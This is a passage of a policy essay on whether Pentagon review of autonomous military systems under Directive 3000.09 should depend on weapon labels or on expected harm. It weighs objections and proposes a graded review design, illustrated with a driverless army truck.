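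Deliberate force fits the premise less well. A loitering munition that works perfectly kills people, so a simple count of expected harm would rank the most effective weapon as the worst. The count has to leave out harm that commanders intend and the law allows. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does something similar by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It also requires safeguards and testing in keeping with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. The department therefore already uses consequence-based reasoning for weapons, but only after a system has been classed as a weapon.

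The premise about labels is too strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army has 1,000 systems, of which 100 are weapons, and that 80 of the weapons and 45 of the other systems could kill a bystander through an error. Then 80% of the weapons are dangerous but only 5% of the other systems are, so the label is a good predictor of danger. Yet a rule that covers only weapons would miss 45 of the 125 dangerous systems, more than a third.

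Whether a system is classed as a weapon helps predict deliberate force, since people buy weapons to use force, but it is a poor guide to accidents. An autonomous truck's driving software is equally likely to fail to detect a pedestrian with or without a gun on the roof. The label "non-lethal" helps predict how deadly each shot will be, since a sponge round is less likely to kill than a missile, but it does not indicate how many rounds a turret will fire in a year.

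The conclusion also holds only if officials can estimate a system's harm more accurately than they could from its label, a premise the argument leaves out. If they can't, even a crude label may be the better guide. The argument does support the narrower conclusion that a weapon label is good reason to review a system and that its absence does little to justify skipping review.

### Is killing by machine a separate question?

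Some critics would reject ranking systems by expected harm. In 2013 Christof Heyns argued that machines lack both morality and mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, an accidental death under a truck is a terrible misfortune, but a machine that selects and kills a person wrongs him even if the attack was lawful. The law also treats murder and careless driving differently, although in many countries traffic kills more people than murder does. If this is right, the line between weapons and other systems is not arbitrary, and a ranking by expected harm cannot replace it.

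This is a good reason for a special review of machines that target people, but it doesn't justify exempting the casualty list from a serious review of another kind. Both systems can warrant review even if one wrong is worse than the other.

The directive's requirement for senior review also doesn't match the moral concern about machines deciding who dies. An unsupervised interceptor that rams empty drones needs the review even though it doesn't decide to kill anyone, while a missile that kills everyone in a building doesn't need it if an operator chose the building. Someone with that concern may also have qualms about a machine that decides which patients wait longest for surgery.

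### Too many systems for three officials

Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, according to CSIS. If the Pentagon had as many types of unmanned system and sent each through both stages of senior review, officials would have 800 decisions to make. At five a week, a heavy load for people with other jobs, this would take about three years, and new types would keep arriving. The officials would probably start approving files they had barely read. The loitering munition would then get a worse review than it does now, and the truck's review would be mostly a formality.

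Some features of the present process would reduce the load. Officials review each type of system, not each copy, so 500 identical trucks need one approval at each stage. The directive also lets an earlier approval cover a later system that is not substantially different. Early research is exempt, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, emphasised in 2023. Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still experimental at that time.

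But three officials still could not review every support system properly, so the objection holds against any plan that extends senior review to all of them. It is much weaker against a plan that grades the level of review. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) recommend grading human control even for weapons, in a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of autonomous weapons. They reject a single standard for everything from a weapon that hunts targets of opportunity in populated areas to a defence against incoming rockets, for which milder control may be enough. They are writing about human control in use, not approval before purchase, but the same reasoning applies to how much time a reviewer should spend on each system.

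### Whether existing rules are enough

A safety engineer could object that the gap hardly exists. The military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, already requires programmes to study how the truck could kill someone, in more detail than the three senior officials would. The Food and Drug Administration can demand clinical evidence for an automated blood pump, and airworthiness authorities check cargo aircraft. Another reviewer would repeat their work, and each might be less careful on the assumption that the other had checked.

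The engineer is mostly right about the pump, and a new reviewer should accept the regulator's findings on it. The engineer's case is weaker for the truck, because the safety standard doesn't require tests against an enemy who moves the road markers, and the programme's own engineers supply the estimates that determine who must accept the risk. It isn't clear that any existing reviewer has to examine whether the casualty list software is designed to save lives or to return soldiers to duty.

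The Pentagon could correct these faults without a new system of review. It could add deception tests to the safety standard, have someone outside the programme estimate the risk, and require a senior doctor to approve triage weights. These amendments might achieve much of what a larger reform would, at a lower cost. They would help less with a robot carrying a patient on an automated pump, because each part could pass its own review and the combination could still fail. They would also not cover the target-ranking software, which has no medical regulator and no obvious place in the safety standard's list of hazards.

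### Who decides what counts as significant

Consequence-based rules rely on phrases such as "significant risk", and the people who first interpret them usually work for the programme under review. Blanchard and colleagues accept that such judgments are partly subjective. Regulators may disagree about the same deployment or change their ratings over time, and developers may eventually stop taking the ratings seriously. According to Just Security, defence contractors can be expected to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

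Under Blanchard and colleagues' illustrative risk matrix, as under the military safety standard, the risk rating depends on whether an official assesses a single supply truck or the whole fleet. The matrix has five grades of severity and five bands of likelihood, each band 20 percentage points wide. On the invented figures used earlier, a single truck has about a 3% chance of killing someone over its life. That falls in the lowest band, where even the worst grade of harm is only a "low" risk. For the fleet of 500, a death is almost certain and the risk becomes "extreme".

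The same paper suggests a partial remedy. If a low estimate rests on weak evidence, assessors can treat it like a well-supported estimate in the next band up. The single truck would then move from "low" to "high", and its makers would have a reason to collect better data. The rule would still have to specify in advance whether to assess one truck or all 500. Assessing the whole fleet is better, because villagers have to share the road with all of it.

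Programmes also interpret the present labels, since a service can decide that its jammer is not a weapon or that its drone is semi-autonomous. But outsiders can at least see a gun on a roof, while a 3% chance of harm can't be observed directly. A consequence-based rule would be harder to evade if it relied on visible facts wherever possible. It could presume that software is dangerous if it ranks patients, and that a vehicle is dangerous if it exceeds a certain weight and speed and shares a road with people. A programme that disagreed would have to persuade someone outside it.

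### What a delay costs

Some Pentagon leaders saw even the original weapons review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade", according to Lawfare. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force told Vincent in October that it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" when the threat was moving fast. CSIS wants the directive to cover more software, but it also warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It points out that rescuing two American airmen shot down over Iran in April 2026 took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, which would have been unnecessary if the downed aircraft had been uncrewed.

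Delaying the use of driverless trucks can also do great harm. Suppose the trucks could replace 240 convoys a year, each as dangerous as an Afghan fuel convoy in 2007, and avoid all the casualties. Those fuel convoys had about one casualty for every 24 convoys, so if a review held the trucks back for six months, about five soldiers would be killed or wounded who otherwise would not have been. Those casualties would be hard to justify if the review found nothing wrong.

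Approvals for counter-drone weapons have historically been lengthy, as Vincent reported in November, but no weapon of any kind had gone through senior review by 2019. At least until then, most of the delay must have had other causes.

A review can also allow limited use before testing is complete. The October 2024 framework from the Executive Office of the President encouraged agencies to finish their testing through pilots and limited releases, with close monitoring. The army could use the trucks on closed military roads while testers evaluated them on crowded ones. It would get some of the benefit early, although the most dangerous convoy routes may be the last to qualify.

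The remaining disagreement is about whose safety counts for more. Early use benefits soldiers but puts much of the risk on the people who live beside the road. Blanchard and colleagues cite the just war principle of "due care", under which soldiers should accept greater danger to themselves to reduce the danger to civilians. Anyone who accepts this principle will not think that saving five soldiers automatically justifies the deaths of three villagers. A commander who has written to the families of dead drivers may disagree, and a risk matrix cannot settle their disagreement.

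### A combined design

Most of the objections are to replacing the weapon label or to sending every system to the same three people for review. A design that did neither would keep senior review where Directive 3000.09 now requires it and sort all other systems by consequence, including support systems and weapons exempt from senior review, such as the jammer. This design is a synthesis made for analysis. It borrows grading from Amoroso and Tamburrini and the link between risk and safeguards from Blanchard and colleagues, but none of them proposes it.

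| Type of review | When it applies | Who approves | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written record | No plausible error could seriously injure anyone | The programme, with its reasons on file | Software that logs fuel use |
| Outside review | An error could seriously injure someone, but a death is very unlikely | A safety office outside the programme | Truck at walking pace in a fenced depot |
| High-consequence review | An error could plausibly kill | A senior official who does not answer for the schedule, after independent tests | Truck on open roads, casualty list, target ranking, jammer above a town |
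| Senior review | Directive 3000.09 requires it | Three senior officials | Sponge-round turret, loitering munition |

The written record matters because a programme office doesn't currently have to explain why its product is not a weapon. Under this design it would have to give a reason for the lightest oversight, and an auditor could later compare that reason with what happened.

A system would need a new classification whenever its task, payload or setting changed substantially. The directive already has a similar rule for weapons that have passed senior review. These weapons need another review if their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer fits. The combined design would extend that rule to systems that have never carried a weapon.

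### One truck, from purchase to gun turret

Suppose the army buys 20 driverless trucks for a fenced depot, where they move at walking pace among trained staff. The trucks go to outside review. The safety office confirms that the emergency stop works and that visitors cannot wander in. The review takes a few weeks and adds little to what the safety standard already requires.

A year later the army wants to buy 480 more and use them all on public roads. The truck runs the same software, but it now needs high-consequence review because the setting has changed. Independent testers move road markers, feed the truck false positions and have a dummy in camouflage appear from behind a wall. If the cameras do badly at dusk, the official can approve only daytime driving until the makers improve them. On the same invented figures as before, the fleet will kill about one person a year, so the official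 has to ask whether human drivers would do worse.

Next the army sends the fleet to a region where five times as many people walk along the roads. If the danger rises in proportion, the expected number of deaths goes from one a year to five, even though the trucks have not changed. The new setting therefore reopens the review. Changing the load from water to artillery shells also reopens it, because a crash that once threatened one pedestrian could now set fire to a row of houses. Reviewers would then look at routes and fire protection but would not need to repeat the tests with the dummy.

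Then a commander asks for a remotely operated machine gun on the roof. The armed truck now comes under Directive 3000.09, but it does not need senior review as long as an operator selects every target. Under the present rules, the army would not have to test the truck against an enemy who adapts until this point, when 500 are already in service. Under the combined design, it would have done most of that testing before buying the other 480.

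Finally, engineers propose an update that lets the gun choose its own targets. If it would fire at people, the directive requires senior review before formal development of the update and again before fielding, because the change turns a non-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. The three officials would also receive the existing file on the truck's known weaknesses, including its poor vision at dusk, which would matter if the gun used the same cameras. If the gun would only shoot down drones under an operator's supervision to protect the truck, the directive exempts it from senior review. The combined design would still require high-consequence review, because bullets that miss a drone could hit people on the ground.

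### Costs and missing evidence

The design needs reviewers the Pentagon may not have. Suppose 60 types of system require high-consequence review each year, and each review occupies three people for two months. That would take 30 full-time staff, as many as the independent testing office's entire civilian workforce after the 2025 cuts. Without new posts, the reviewers would either cause long delays or approve whatever the programmes sent them.

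Each boundary would also tempt programmes to avoid review. A programme could promise walking pace on paper but leave the speed limit as a setting that any mechanic can change. Reclassification also works only if somebody notices the change. Soldiers improvise, as a Ukrainian brigade did in September when it used an ammunition robot to evacuate wounded civilians. It would have been absurd to make the brigade wait for a new review. Commanders would need an emergency exception, but without an end date and a report afterwards, it would soon become the normal way to change a system's job. The 2024 framework set a useful precedent by requiring chief AI officers to reassess a waiver if the conditions of use changed significantly.

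It is harder to say whether the design would save lives. DefenseScoop reported in 2023 that the Pentagon was keeping silent about its senior reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many dangerous faults the reviews have found. There is also no public count of the systems that programmes have classed as non-weapons, or of the injuries those systems have caused. The 2024 framework came closest to a trial of consequence-based review, but its minimum practices applied for only about 13 months, and no public evaluation seems to exist. The incident repository in the Senate committee's bill, described by the Arms Control Association, would help if it recorded near misses involving unarmed systems as well as weapons.

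The Pentagon could test the classification step cheaply before reorganising anything. It could take the files of 60 programmes from ten years ago, remove the later accident records, and ask two teams to independently assign each system a level of review. If the teams disagreed about a third of the systems, the levels would be too vague to use. If they mostly agreed, officials could use the accident records to check whether the levels predicted deaths and injuries any better than classification as a weapon did.
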